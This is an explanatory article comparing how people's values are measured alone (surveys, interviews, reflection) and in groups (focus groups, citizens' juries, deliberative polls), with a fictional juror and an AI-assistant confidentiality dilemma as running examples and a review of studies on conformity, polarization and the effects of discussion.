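# Measuring people's values alone or in deliberating groups

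## What does it mean to measure values alone or in a group?

Public bodies, hospitals and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) all have reasons to find out what people value. They can question people one at a time, in a questionnaire or an interview, or bring them together to talk before anyone answers. The same people may report different values in the two settings, so the choice of setting may affect what the public appears to think is right about medical privacy or how a machine should act.

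### Why researchers have to elicit values

A value is something a person considers good, right or important, such as honesty or the safety of her family. A passing want, such as wanting coffee, is not a value, and neither is a factual belief, such as the belief that coffee keeps people awake. According to the psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022), values are tied to feelings, motivate action and serve as standards for judging what to do. They also apply across situations, whereas attitudes and norms usually concern a specific action or object. People also rank their values, but someone who values both loyalty and honesty may not learn which she ranks higher until a friend asks her to lie.

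Because values are so general, they are hard to infer from behaviour. A father who reads his daughter's messages may act from care or from a wish to control her, and another father who cares just as much may leave her phone alone. Researchers therefore ask people about their values. Elicitation is any procedure that gets people to state or show their values so that someone can record them.

According to *Knowing What You Want* (2011), it is an "article of faith" among those who study judgment that people have reasonably well-defined opinions and that careful questioning can bring them out undistorted. In *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012) start instead from the premise that nobody can know in advance what they want in every possible situation, so people have to construct specific preferences from more basic values when the need arises.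 If this is right, the wording of a question and the form of the reply help produce the answer, especially when the issue is complex and unfamiliar.

In two "public value forums" on long-term energy policy in West Germany, members of the public gave intuitive judgments and also worked through a formal model, which builds an overall judgment from the weight a person gives each consideration. *Eliciting Public Values for Complex Policy Decisions* reports substantial conflict between the values the two procedures elicited from the same people. The participants were eager to remove the inconsistencies and did so. This counts against the idea that such answers are arbitrary, but it also means that either procedure alone would have given a misleading record of their values.

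Questions about AI are often unfamiliar in this way. Suppose a man tells an AI assistant that he has started drinking again, and his worried sister later asks the assistant how he is. Should it tell her about the drinking? Few people have an answer ready, so they have to work one out from what they think about family, promises and safety. Asking them only whether they value privacy would not help. The political scientist James Fishkin points out in *Deliberative Public Consultation via Deliberative Polling* that general values quickly turn into slogans outside a context, and that particular choices show how much weight people give them.

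### The settings, from least contact to most

In a survey, the respondent picks a reply to a fixed question. Researchers can put the same question to thousands of people and learn how many hold each opinion, but they learn much less about how firmly people hold it. *Effectiveness of Public Deliberation Methods for Gathering Input* (2015) classes both opinion surveys and focus groups as methods for gathering initial, intuitive responses, which are good for measuring how common and varied opinions are, but not how stable or deep they are. An individual interview adds one other person, who can ask what the respondent means and why she thinks so, though a good interviewer does not argue with her.

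Guided solitary reflection means thinking a question through alone, with the help of prompts. The prompts might ask the person to write down the best reason on each side, to imagine being first the brother and then the sister, and then to answer again. Prompts can bring in other people's arguments, so this setting can be closer to a discussion than an interview is. People can also weigh reasons without company. The philosopher Philip Pettit (2024), in *The Two Roles of Deliberation in Democracy*, describes individual deliberation as considering premises that support one option over the others. Much of the time people act out of habit, with deliberation as a backup if habit fails, and prompts get them to deliberate.

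A focus group is a moderated conversation that researchers hold to learn what people think and why. Kitzinger (1995), in *Qualitative Research*, recommends four to eight people and a session of one to two hours. Participants question one another, swap anecdotes and comment on each other's experiences instead of answering the researcher in turn. In a common exercise, the group sorts statement cards into piles, for instance by degree of agreement. Kitzinger cares more about the discussion this generates than about the final layout of the cards, and advises against reporting focus group results as percentages.

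In a citizens' jury, a small group of lay people hears evidence, discusses it and gives a recommendation. *Sharing linked data sets for research* (Teng, Bentley and colleagues, 2019) describes an event of this type in Vancouver about researchers' access to linked personal records. The organisers posted each participant a booklet two weeks beforehand. On the first day, five speakers, including a privacy advocate, a patient and a member of an Indigenous community, argued openly from their own perspectives, because the organisers believed that no position on an ethical question is neutral. The participants then worked for four days over two weekends, in groups of six to eight and as a whole group. When the whole group began to agree on something, a facilitator helped the members draft a statement, which they edited together and put to a vote. Of the 28 people who began, 23 finished, and they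 voted on 19 statements.

Four days is close to the norm. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, studied close to 300 deliberative processes in *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* and advises meeting in person for at least four full days. Some deliberations are shorter. The Canadian deliberation on kidney allocation in *Adding epitope compatibility to deceased donor kidney allocation criteria* ran online for five two-hour sessions.

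The deliberative poll, which Fishkin devised in 1988, combines a survey with discussion. Organisers survey a random sample, typically of 200 people or more, then send them balanced briefing materials and invite them to a weekend of small moderated groups and plenary sessions, where competing experts answer questions from the groups. At the end, participants answer the same questionnaire again, confidentially. By contrast, Fishkin argues, even a jury of 25 is too small to test whether its members represent the public or whether their opinions changed more than chance would explain. *Internal dynamics at work* (Lindell, 2023) likewise describes a jury as demographically diverse but not statistically representative.

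### Why a focus group is not yet a deliberating group

Focus groups and juries both bring people together to talk, but for different purposes. *What is Collective Deliberation?* (Xiromeriti, 2025) defines collective deliberation as shared reasoning about a common question that leaves room for reasonable disagreement and that the group has to resolve by examining reasons for and against. Friends chatting about French wines are not deliberating by this definition, because they have nothing to resolve. People who listen to the same speech and then think about it separately are not deliberating either, because they don't reason together. A question about when a train arrives doesn't call for deliberation, because a timetable can answer it.

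A focus group usually discusses a topic without having to settle a question. Its members may only tell stories and contradict each other, and the researcher can still consider the session a success. *Public values and plurality in health priority setting* adopts a minimum definition of public deliberation that requires balanced factual information, diverse perspectives, and the freedom to discuss many viewpoints and to "challenge and test competing moral claims". Focus groups don't have to meet any of these requirements, and many researchers deliberately make them homogeneous so that participants can build on shared experience.

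The boundary between focus groups and deliberation is not sharp, since a focus group can deliberate for a while. Kitzinger's facilitators may urge participants to keep debating and confront them with their inconsistencies, and she suggests "changes of mind" as a category for coding the transcript. Deliberative polls are also hard to classify, because participants weigh reasons together but never adopt a position as a group, which Xiromeriti's definition seems to require. Pettit distinguishes a "team of deliberators", who reason with one another, each in her own name, from a "deliberative team", who reason together in the name of the group. The small groups of a deliberative poll fit the first description, and a jury drafting its recommendation fits the second. Both count as group deliberation in the ordinary broad sense, because participants give each other reasons and may change their minds.

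### One person in three settings

Denise is a fictional 58-year-old bookkeeper whose late father hid an illness from his family. An interviewer asks her whether the assistant should tell the sister about the drinking. She says yes, because families need to know these things. The interviewer then asks whether she would want something she had said in confidence passed on. She hesitates, but still says yes.

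Denise might instead be in a focus group of seven. Early on, a man describes how his sister-in-law used news of this sort against his brother in a custody case, and several people shake their heads. When Denise speaks, she says she supposes it depends on the family. The moderator doesn't press for a conclusion and later writes about a tension between care and privacy. Denise has written on a slip of paper, which the moderator collects at the door, that she would still tell the sister.

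In the jury, Denise deliberates with nineteen other people for four days. A doctor warns that patients who fear exposure stop talking to anyone. An engineer explains that the assistant often cannot check whether the person typing really is the sister. A mother whose son drank himself to death argues against keeping the secret. After much redrafting, seventeen of the twenty jurors, including Denise, vote for a statement that the assistant should keep the man's confidence, urge him to talk to somebody he trusts, and alert others only if his life is in immediate danger. On her own, Denise would have chosen a lower threshold than "immediate danger", but she can accept the wording.

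The records now show a yes, an "it depends" and a no with an exception, but this does not mean that Denise's values changed. In every setting she cared about the man's safety and gave some weight to keeping confidences, and the engineer's one fact might have changed her answer in the interview too. Real people do not always change their answers. Lindell stresses that good deliberation does not imply a change of opinion, and that participants may leave with a clearer understanding of the opinion they brought.

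### What differs between the settings

The usual ways of measuring values alone and in a group differ in several ways, not only in whether people take part alone or together.

| Setting | Information supplied | Usual time | Other people's reasons | Other people's positions | Who is watching | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Little or none | Minutes | No | No | Nobody, or an interviewer | Private answer |
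| Individual interview | Little | About an hour | No | No | The interviewer | Private answer, with reasons |
| Guided solitary reflection | Whatever the prompts contain | Minutes to hours | Only through prompts | Usually not | Nobody | Private answer |
| Focus group | Little | One to two hours | Yes, as they come up | Yes | Participants and moderator | Record of the talk |
| Citizens' jury | Briefing and speakers | Several days | Yes | Yes | Participants and facilitators | Group verdict |
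| Deliberative poll | Briefing and expert panels | A weekend, plus preparation | Yes | Yes | Participants and moderator, until the final questionnaire | Private answers |

Comparing a survey with a jury therefore means comparing two bundles of conditions. In *Deliberative polling*, Fishkin and Luskin (2007) acknowledge that the difference between the first and last questionnaires in their own method measures the effect of the entire treatment, including whatever people read, thought and discussed at home once they knew that the weekend was coming. A further questionnaire on arrival helps to separate the effect of the weekend from that of the run-up. The selected results in Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* include a 2007 poll in Sofia, where the share of participants who agreed that Roma should live in separate neighbourhoods fell from 43 to 21 per cent. The change is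 large and concerns something people value, but those two figures don't show how much of it came from talking. Deliberation can also include time away from the group, as in Vancouver, where participants could reflect at home and talk the matter over with family and friends between the two weekends.

Researchers also need to distinguish other people's reasons from their positions, though people in a discussion nearly always learn both together. "He will stop confiding in anyone" is a reason, and Denise could weigh it without knowing who gave it. If she hears that most of the room disagrees with her, she is learning about their positions. A researcher could supply either without the other, for instance by handing out arguments without saying who made them or how many people agreed.

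The presence of other people can make someone less willing to speak openly, or more. In discussions that Kitzinger held in a home for old people, some residents interrupted anyone who criticised the staff with cries of "you can't complain". *How to use and assess qualitative research methods* accordingly warns that focus groups may suit sensitive topics poorly. Kitzinger thinks groups can also make such topics easier to discuss, because bolder members break the ice for shy ones. She cites a study of the lovers of people with AIDS in which the groups voiced more anger at the medical community than individual interviewees did. This is limited evidence, from one study of one aggrieved population, but it is reason enough not to assume that people speak freely in an interview and guardedly in a group, especially as an interviewer is also an audience.

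The form of the output matters most for what a researcher may claim afterwards. A private answer is one person's judgment, recorded without the other participants seeing it. A group verdict is a single judgment that the group reaches by consensus or vote. Fishkin prefers private answers even after discussion because, he argues, jurors strive for consensus and find it hard to resist group pressure, whereas a confidential questionnaire works like a secret ballot. He is defending his own method, but his argument does not depend on who designed it.

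Teng and colleagues instead asked participants for advice on how people with different interests could live under common rules. They left individual quotations out of their results because a quotation would reflect one participant's view rather than the statement the group had negotiated. A verdict of this kind shows what everyone in the group can accept. A juror may sincerely vote for a rule that she would not have written, as Denise did, so recording her vote as her value would be a mistake. Votes can also understate agreement, since some participants in Vancouver hesitated to vote for statements they agreed with because they believed the measure was already in place.

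Organisers can collect both individual and group views. Kitzinger suggests following a focus group with a short questionnaire or a private conversation with the researcher. *Public Deliberation Process on Patient Perspectives on Health Information Sharing* describes a deliberation among current and former cancer patients as a chance to collect views from individuals, small groups and the full group.

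### Why the choice matters for AI

Developers train many AI systems on data about human preferences. In a common arrangement, a rater working alone reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one, and the developer then adjusts the system to produce more answers of the kind that raters prefer. This is close to the survey in the table, because raters have little time, get no briefing on the moral question, hear no one else's reasons and answer privately. Any effect this setting has on their judgments carries over to the system. If most raters respond as Denise did in her interview, the assistant will lean towards telling the sister in a very large number of families.

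Some researchers have asked whether individual judgments are the right thing to collect. Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, want powerful AI to follow "the will of humanity", which they define as the set of every person's final, deliberate judgments about possible futures. They acknowledge an argument for counting only some of these judgments, such as those that come out of collective deliberation, but decline to build that restriction into their definition. Their choice keeps Denise's own view in the data, but it also means they need a rule for turning many judgments into one decision, and they take no firm position on which rule is right. The assistant has to respond before that is settled, because the sister has already asked.

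## Why would talking with others change the values a person reports?

Denise gave a different answer in each of her three settings. Her values may have changed, so that she now weighs secrecy and safety differently. She may have kept the same values but reported different ones because other people were listening. Or she may have learned a fact that changed her judgment about the assistant without changing her values.

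Researchers can rarely tell from the session which of these happened. The basic check is to ask people again in private after the group has gone home, and again some weeks later. People who were answering for the audience should return to their earlier answers, while those whose values changed should keep their new answers and also respond differently to related questions that the group never discussed. The check is imperfect, because some people repeat a public answer to stay consistent, and a person who sincerely changed her mind can change it back.

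### New arguments

The simplest reason to answer differently is that someone has made a good point. The change is then sincere, but it may not be a change of values. Luskin, Sood and colleagues write in *Deliberative Distortions* that people who weigh the merits of a policy see more clearly how it would serve or thwart their values and interests, and may also come to see those values and interests more clearly. Someone can better understand how a policy would affect what they value without revising any value.

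In a deliberation that Fishkin describes in his book *Can Deliberation Cure the Ills of Democracy?*, support among Republican participants for forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79 to 40 per cent (Colorado Politics, 2026). Many of them had worried that these immigrants paid no taxes and might commit crimes, and they learned in the discussions that undocumented immigrants do pay sales and Social Security taxes and have low crime rates. If that explains the shift, the participants changed their minds about whether undocumented immigrants pay their share and obey the law, but still believed that people should.

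The two percentages would look the same, however, if the participants had grown more sympathetic to immigrants or had become reluctant to sound harsh. A conditional question could separate a change in factual beliefs from a change in sympathy. Before and after the discussion, researchers could ask whether the government should still make these immigrants leave if they paid taxes and rarely broke the law. Someone who answers no both times but stops supporting the policy has changed a factual belief. Someone whose answer changes may be giving a different weight to something she values.

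In Denise's jury, the engineer supplied a fact. The bereaved mother told the jurors little about alcohol that they didn't already know, but she may have changed how much a kept secret mattered to them.

### Why people miss these arguments on their own

Denise could have thought of the doctor's objection alone, but the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber have a theory of why she probably would not. *Talking It Out With Others vs. Deliberation Within* (Landemore and Mercier, 2012) contrasts this theory with the classical view that people reason to improve their own beliefs. Reasoning serves that purpose poorly. People have trouble with simple arguments in abstract form and often fail to override intuitions that are plainly wrong. Further reasoning sometimes makes them overconfident or helps them hold on to a discredited belief. They also show confirmation bias, looking for arguments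 that support the side they already favour.

Mercier and Sperber's argumentative theory holds that reasoning evolved so that people could convince others and evaluate others' arguments. A speaker trying to persuade someone has little use for objections to her own position, so confirmation bias helps her. A listener wants to change her mind only for good reasons, so she has a motive to examine what she hears. When two people disagree, each looks for arguments for her own side and can check the other's, so both hear the arguments for each side without either having to be impartial.

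Landemore and Mercier's definition of deliberation requires this exchange. One person argues from her point of view, another examines the argument from a view at least partly opposed to it and replies with her own argument, and the first person then examines the reply. A single person can deliberate by playing both parts, but they expect this to be uncommon because confirmation bias is strong. If someone sitting alone only thinks of more reasons for her opinion, they count that as reasoning but not as deliberation.

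The political theorists Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer argue that private thought, or "deliberation within", changes more minds than talk does. They rely on an Australian citizens' jury whose members changed their attitudes mostly before the formal discussion. Landemore and Mercier object that the jurors had already been questioning witnesses and chatting over lunch, so the case does not isolate the effect of private thought. Trials that separate discussion from reading and reflection are a better test than one jury.

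The theory is easier to apply to facts than to values. Some of the best evidence that Landemore and Mercier cite shows that groups do better on factual questions when their members disagree. They also cite work on problems with no single best answer, where people can still tell stronger arguments from weaker ones. Whether a brother's confidence outweighs his sister's worry may be a harder question than either kind. Another juror might notice that Denise is really arguing about her father, but nobody can prove her wrong to care more about safety than about secrecy. The theory gives good reason to expect that people will consider more things in a discussion, and weaker reason to expect that they will reach a better answer. It also suggests that reading a page of opposing arguments could have some of the same effect as talking with a group, although Denise would get no reply if she dismissed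 what she read.

### Other people's positions

Hearing others' answers can change what people report, even when no one gives reasons. Suppose Denise rates the importance of keeping confidences at 5 out of 7, then hears people who seem to value it no more than she does rate it at 6. She may move to 6 just to use the scale as they do, without valuing confidences any more than before. A researcher could find this out by asking her to choose between two concrete outcomes instead of giving a number. Alternatively, she may think of herself as unusually loyal, discover that she is average in this group, and raise her rating to stay above average. She might be keeping up appearances, or her standards might really have risen, and only a later private answer would help to distinguish the two.

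People conform to groups, and psychologists distinguish two motives. In informational conformity, people follow others because they think the others know better, and their own beliefs change, at least for a while. In normative conformity, people follow others to fit in or win approval, and can say things they don't believe. In Solomon Asch's experiments, for example, some participants endorsed a group's wrong answer about the length of a line although they knew the right one.

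Bocian, Gonidis and Everett (2024), in *Moral conformity in a digital world*, adapted Asch's method to judgments of moral character. At home, 103 participants recruited through a Polish university read 20 one-sentence descriptions of questionable behaviour, such as a woman spanking her child with a spatula over bad grades, and marked each person as mainly good or mainly bad. Two weeks later they came to a laboratory and answered again, this time aloud and after three people who were secretly working with the experimenters and always contradicted the participant's earlier private answer. On average, participants switched to the group's side 43 per cent of the time. They switched less when the person described had harmed someone (32 per cent) than when the person had been unfair (52 per cent).

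The figure of 43 per cent probably overstates the effect of the group. The confederates always took the opposite side, so every change of mind counted as conformity, and there was no control group that answered twice without pressure to show how many people would have switched anyway. Bocian and colleagues reply that moral judgments are fairly stable, with correlations of around 0.6 to 0.7 over about a week. But if opinions on a case split evenly and follow a normal distribution, correlations of that size imply that 25 to 30 per cent of two-way answers would change without any pressure. The researchers had also chosen mostly ambivalent cases, on which people switch easily. On one description of a breach of an ordinary social norm, only 7 of the 103 participants switched. Pressure very likely explains some of the 43 per cent, but this design cannot show how much.

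It is also unclear whether the participants believed their new answers, because the researchers do not report asking them a third time in private. In a second study, 138 participants from a British university faced three avatars in virtual reality. They switched answers 30 per cent of the time when they thought people controlled the avatars and 26 per cent when they thought an AI did, a difference that was not statistically significant. Bocian and colleagues reason that people have little reason to seek an algorithm's approval, so the participants may have used the group as a guide to unclear cases. That inference is weaker because ordinary inconsistency might produce similar rates of switching.

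### Unpopular views that people hide

Participants can give in to a group without voicing agreement, by keeping quiet or answering vaguely. The economist Timur Kuran calls misrepresenting what one wants because of perceived social pressure "preference falsification". By definition, it changes only the value a person states. Denise did this in the focus group, as her slip of paper showed.

Hiding a view can still change what other people think. If everyone who would tell the sister stays silent, the others hear arguments for only one side and may mistake the silence for agreement. A false report can then help change someone else's mind, and a private questionnaire at the end would record that change as real.

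Sobeh, Vakrat and Shamay-Tsoory (2025), in *Interbrain Synchrony Mitigates Extremism Within Echo Chambers*, offer some indirect evidence that people hide their views in groups. They put 188 people into 47 groups of four. Each person privately rated a proposed solution to a moral dilemma from 1 (completely inappropriate) to 8 (completely appropriate). The group then had 140 seconds to agree on a rating, after which everyone rated the solution again in private. Each group did this for ten dilemmas. When members' initial private ratings fell on both sides of the scale's midpoint, the group voiced both sides in only 65 per cent of discussions. This happened in 75 per cent of discussions when members were split two against two, and 60 per cent when they were split one against three.

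Sobeh and colleagues suggest that some people censored themselves, and a lone dissenter would plausibly feel the most pressure to do so. But one dissenter is also less likely than two to get a chance to speak, especially in 140 seconds. The researchers counted ratings of 4 and 5 as opposing opinions, so some of the silent members may have had hardly any view to hide. A more direct test would be to have a group vote openly and then, minutes later, vote on the same question by secret ballot. If members are hiding their views, the two counts should differ, and the gap should widen as dissenters become more outnumbered.

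### Having to justify an answer, and sharing a verdict

People can start to revise an answer before anybody else has spoken. Landemore and Mercier cite research suggesting that people can deliberate better alone when they expect to have to defend their position to others. Denise might look for her reasons on the drive to the first session, find that they are poor, and change her mind. Or she might settle on whatever answer is easiest to defend. She might choose "He told it that in confidence" because it sounds more respectable to strangers than "I would just want to know," even if the latter expresses what matters most to her.

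Researchers could test whether preparing to justify an answer changes what people think or only what they tell an audience. They could warn people that they will have to explain themselves, without revealing what the audience thinks, then cancel the meeting and ask for a private answer. If a person keeps her new answer after the cancellation, the preparation has changed what she thinks, but if she returns to her old one, she was preparing for the audience. A good interviewer who asks "why?" may set off the same process, so it is not limited to groups.

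Shared responsibility arises only in groups that must make a decision. Jurors may accept a compromise, as Denise did, without changing their values. They may also go along with a harsher or riskier choice than they would make themselves, because no juror is solely responsible for a joint verdict. To test whether jurors' values changed or they only went along, researchers can ask each juror for a private answer straight after the vote and compare it with the verdict. They can also compare groups that have to decide with groups that only talk. Luskin and colleagues note that making a collective decision may alter the effects of discussion.

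### Group polarization

Some of these mechanisms can combine to push a group in one direction. Suppose five people rate how important it is that the assistant keep the brother's confidence, on a scale from 1 to 7, and their ratings are 5, 5, 6, 6 and 7. After an hour's discussion, the ratings are 6, 6, 6, 6 and 7. The mean has risen from 5.8 to 6.2, and the spread (standard deviation) has fallen from about 0.75 to 0.40. If all five had simply converged on their old average, the mean would still be 5.8, so something must have moved the low raters more than the high ones. This is an example of group polarization, in which members become more alike while their average moves further in the direction it already leaned. The term differs from "polarization" in politics, which usually means that people have split into hostile camps.

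The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who presents polarization as a problem for deliberation, gives two explanations for it. First, members want the group to think well of them, so they move towards what looks like the dominant view, though this may change only what they say. Those in the minority feel this pressure most. Second, members hear a limited set of arguments that mostly favour one side. If most members want to protect the brother, most of what they say will favour protecting him, and each will hear new reasons to go further. These arguments can change what members think.

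*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) describes discussions among 63 Colorado citizens about global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Some groups came from mostly liberal Boulder and others from mostly conservative Colorado Springs. After talking among themselves, the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010) adds that even anonymous statements of opinion became more extreme and more alike when like-minded people deliberated. This counts against the idea that members were only trying to impress each other, although an anonymous answer given soon after a discussion is weak evidence of what they would think a month later.

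In a larger study, *Deliberating About Dollars*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) examined punitive awards by more than 500 mock juries, with over 3,000 members in all. A jury's award was systematically higher than the median sum its members had favoured before deliberating. They attribute this "severity shift" to a rhetorical asymmetry that favours arguments for higher sums. The shift would be sincere if jurors found those arguments convincing. But the study compared joint verdicts with private answers, so some jurors may have accepted a figure that they still thought too high.

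Luskin and colleagues, who include Fishkin, answer with data from 21 deliberative polls. They examine 2,601 group-issue pairs, each of which is one small group's opinions on one issue before and after deliberation. They put every attitude on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral, and define a group's polarization as

P = (mean after − mean before) × S,

where S is +1 if the group started above 0.5 and −1 if it started below. A positive P means that the group moved towards the nearer extreme, and a negative P means that it moderated. The five raters above go from 0.80 to about 0.87, so their P is about +0.07. If social pressure dominated these discussions, P should be positive on average and in well over half of the pairs. Luskin and colleagues find no routine or strong polarization, and if anything a faint moderation. The groups became only slightly more alike. Nor did they routinely move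 towards the opinions of their male, richer or better-educated members.

Luskin and colleagues think opinions moderated slightly because like-minded company and one-sided media had made them more extreme, and balanced discussion undid some of that. Their result deserves some caution, partly because Fishkin devised the method. An average near zero can also hide a mix of groups that polarized and groups that moderated. Chance also inflates the measured moderation, because a group whose members are close to neutral will land on one side of the midpoint partly by accident and tend to drift back when they answer again. The result is therefore better evidence against strong polarization than for moderation.

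The two camps disagree less about the findings than this exchange suggests. Sunstein (2000) had already accepted that Fishkin's groups do not polarize systematically, and attributed this to a setting where participants receive materials presenting competing claims of fact and value. Luskin and colleagues report that their results depend on how organisers design the deliberation. But comparing deliberative polls with the Colorado groups cannot show whether the mixed membership, the briefing or the moderator prevents polarization.

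The experiment by Sobeh and colleagues gives some evidence about how a group's makeup affects its members' ratings, because every group followed the same procedure and none received a briefing. When all four members had started on the same side of a dilemma, their private ratings afterwards were on average 0.19 points closer to an end of the eight-point scale. When they had started on different sides, their ratings moved 0.19 points toward the middle. These shifts are small, and the researchers did not assign people to agreeing or disagreeing groups but classified each group on each dilemma by its members' first answers.

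Landemore and Mercier would expect this pattern because the members of a like-minded group share a confirmation bias in the same direction. They add that more information need not help such a group, because its members may search it for support for what they already believe. They think it matters whether anyone argues against the prevailing opinion, and that a member playing devil's advocate could be enough. They also argue that people who never consider opposing arguments are not deliberating, so their polarization is no objection to deliberation. Sunstein concedes that this would be a serious question if deliberation requires disagreement, but replies that even like-minded people have different perspectives to exchange.

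An organiser has to choose the participants before knowing whether they will argue, so defining the problem away does not help. A group with mixed views is more likely to argue. In the experiment by Sobeh and colleagues, groups that began divided voiced both sides of a dilemma 65 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for groups that began in agreement. Having people think alone does not obviously solve the problem either, as Landemore and Mercier point out, because a person thinking alone also has a limited pool of arguments. Denise's arguments, for example, come largely from what happened to her father.

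## How much of the change comes from discussion rather than from reading and thinking?

By the time Denise votes in the jury, she has read a booklet, listened to a doctor and an engineer, thought about the case at home and argued about it with nineteen people. Suppose the organisers ask her privately, before and after all this, how important it is that the assistant keep the brother's confidence, and her rating rises from 3 to 5. They can't tell whether the booklet, the speakers, her own thinking or the argument changed her mind, or whether she was just in a different mood.

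A simple comparison of people's answers before and after a process can't separate the effect of discussion from that of reading and thinking. In *Effect of discussion and deliberation on the public's views of priority setting*, Dolan, Cookson and Ferguson invited 60 patients in North Yorkshire to two focus groups on health care priorities, a fortnight apart. If a patient answers differently after both meetings, the discussion may have changed her mind, but so may two weeks of private thought or something she read in between.

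### What a comparison group adds

To measure the effect of discussion, researchers need a comparison group that does everything except discuss. In a hypothetical trial, 300 people privately rate the importance of keeping the brother's confidence on a scale from 1 to 7, and their average is 5.0. They all read the same booklet. The researchers then randomly assign half of them to discuss the case in small groups for an hour and the other half to think about it alone for an hour. Afterward, everyone privately rates its importance again.

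Among the people who read and discussed, the average rises to 5.9. An organiser with no comparison group would credit the discussion with the whole 0.9. But among the people who read and kept thinking alone, the average rises to 5.7. The effect of discussion is the difference between the two rises:

(5.9 − 5.0) − (5.7 − 5.0) = 0.2

The researchers need to assign people by lot because those who volunteer for a discussion may be readier than others to change their minds. The comparison group needs the hour of thinking alone because otherwise the difference between the groups would combine the effect of talking with the effect of spending longer on the question. The researchers could also add a group that answers twice without reading or discussing anything. If that group's average rose from 5.0 to 5.1, repetition would account for 0.1 of the discussion group's rise, reading and thinking for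 0.6, and discussion for 0.2.

Even then, 0.2 is only what an hour of discussion adds for people who have already read the booklet. People who talked without reading might have changed their opinions more, because some of them would have told the others what the booklet covers. So discussion doesn't account for a fixed share of opinion change.

An average can also stay the same when everyone changes their answer, for example if half of a group goes up by one point and half goes down by one. Researchers who want to detect such changes measure how far each person moves and ignore the direction, so going from 3 to 5 and going from 5 to 3 both count as 2. But this measure also includes every answer that changed for no particular reason.

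### How often people change their answers anyway

People often change their answers when asked the same moral question again. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler and colleagues repeatedly asked the same people which patient should receive a single available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Participants changed their answers to the controversial choices 10 to 18 per cent of the time, and only 5 of 52 people were fully consistent. Boerstler and colleagues also cite earlier work in which 8 to 20 per cent of answers switched on sacrificial dilemmas, where harming one person would save others.

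Some of these people were probably close to indifferent, so something small could have swayed them one way on Monday and the other way on Thursday. Others may really have changed their minds between sessions. Asking people the same question repeatedly can't distinguish these cases, but that doesn't matter much for measuring the effect of discussion, because neither kind of change required a group.

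Rehren's *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* compared judgments about sacrificial dilemmas with answers to two standard questionnaires on morality, and found that all three performed similarly on three measures of stability. Asking people about general principles instead of hard cases therefore doesn't seem to solve the problem of unstable answers.

This gives any trial a noise floor, the amount of change researchers should expect when nothing has happened. If about 15 in 100 people would switch anyway, a report that 20 in 100 switched after a discussion is not strong evidence that the discussion had an effect. A shift in the sample's average is harder to attribute to chance, because random switches in opposite directions largely cancel. The trials below use both kinds of measure, and their numbers are not comparable.

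### An Australian jury that moved early

In *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, Goodin and Niemeyer (2003) report that the Australian jurors, who were considering an environmental issue, changed their attitudes more during an information phase than during the formal discussion that followed. This is the best-known evidence that the change comes from private thought, though Landemore and Mercier dispute it.

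The jurors were not alone during the information phase, but a bigger problem is that the information always came before the discussion. Jurors who were ready to change their minds would do so at the first good opportunity, leaving less for the discussion to change. If the discussion had come first, it might have had the larger effect. This was also a single small jury, so a few unusual jurors could have shaped the result. The result still shows that people's views can change a good deal before formal discussion begins.

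### Swapping the order in New Haven

In *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues dealt with the problem of order by building an experiment into a deliberative poll. In March 2002, 132 residents of New Haven, Connecticut, and the surrounding towns spent a weekend on two local issues: whether to expand, maintain or end passenger flights at the regional airport, and whether towns should share the property-tax revenue from new businesses or keep it.

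The organisers divided the participants into sixteen small groups and drew lots. Eight groups discussed the airport on Saturday morning, while the other eight discussed tax sharing. Everybody then answered questions on both issues, and the groups swapped topics for the afternoon. By the midway questionnaire, all the participants had received the same briefing materials and had the same weeks to read, think and talk to their families, so the two sets of groups differed only in what they had just discussed.

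The morning session made a large difference to opinions on tax sharing. Farrar and colleagues scored these opinions from −1 to 1, with positive numbers for people who preferred voluntary or state-encouraged sharing to local control. Participants who had just discussed the issue moved 0.313 towards sharing, from −0.153 to 0.160. Those who had spent the morning on the airport barely moved (−0.012), so on this measure weeks of briefing and private thought had almost no effect before people discussed the issue together. After the swap, the airport groups discussed tax sharing and moved by 0.318. By Sunday, the two halves were almost level, at 0.250 and 0.232.

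On the airport, by contrast, participants who had just discussed it moved by 0.168 away from expansion and those who hadn't discussed it moved by 0.085 in the same direction, a gap small enough to be chance. Farrar and colleagues infer that most of this change happened before the weekend, and they think this is because people already knew the issue well. In the previous year the main local newspaper had run 74 articles on the airport's expansion and had mentioned tax sharing seven times. Their explanation is plausible, but two issues are too few to test it. The airport estimate is also imprecise. Given the standard errors, the true effect of the morning session could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.27, and the top of that range is nearly as large as the effect on tax sharing.

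In the New Haven sessions, participants talked with neighbours in small groups and put questions to a panel of experts and advocates, and they learned a lot. Among those who discussed tax sharing first, the proportion of correct answers to two factual questions on that topic rose from 24 to 64 per cent, compared with 27 to 34 per cent in the other groups. One of the questions was whether state law allows towns to share revenue. Someone who learns that sharing is legal may start to support it without changing her view of what towns owe each other.

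This also makes the disagreement with the Australian jury less stark. The Australian study counted hearing from witnesses as part of the information phase, while the New Haven study counted questioning experts as part of deliberation. Experts could have caused much of the change in both places, and neither design isolates the effect of participants talking to one another.

### Health trials that compared discussion with reading

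Carman, Mallery and colleagues (2015), in *Effectiveness of public deliberation methods for gathering input on issues in healthcare*, ran a much larger trial. They asked members of the public in four parts of the United States whether patients and doctors should be free to make any health decision regardless of the medical evidence, or whether society should sometimes set limits. Everyone received the same background reading. By random assignment, 377 participants only read this material, while 961 also took part in one of four kinds of deliberation.

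The table gives each method's gain in factual knowledge and its effect on two attitudes, which participants rated from 1 to 5. The attitude columns show how much further people moved than those who only read. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the reading group.

| Method | Time | Experts | Gain in correct answers (percentage points) | "It is important to know the evidence" | "Evidence should outweigh preferences" |
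|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 1 hour | None | 8.1 | – | – |
| Brief session | 2 hours | None | 12.5* | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Online deliberative poll | 5 hours | Recorded answers | 10.7 | 0.14* | 0.00 |
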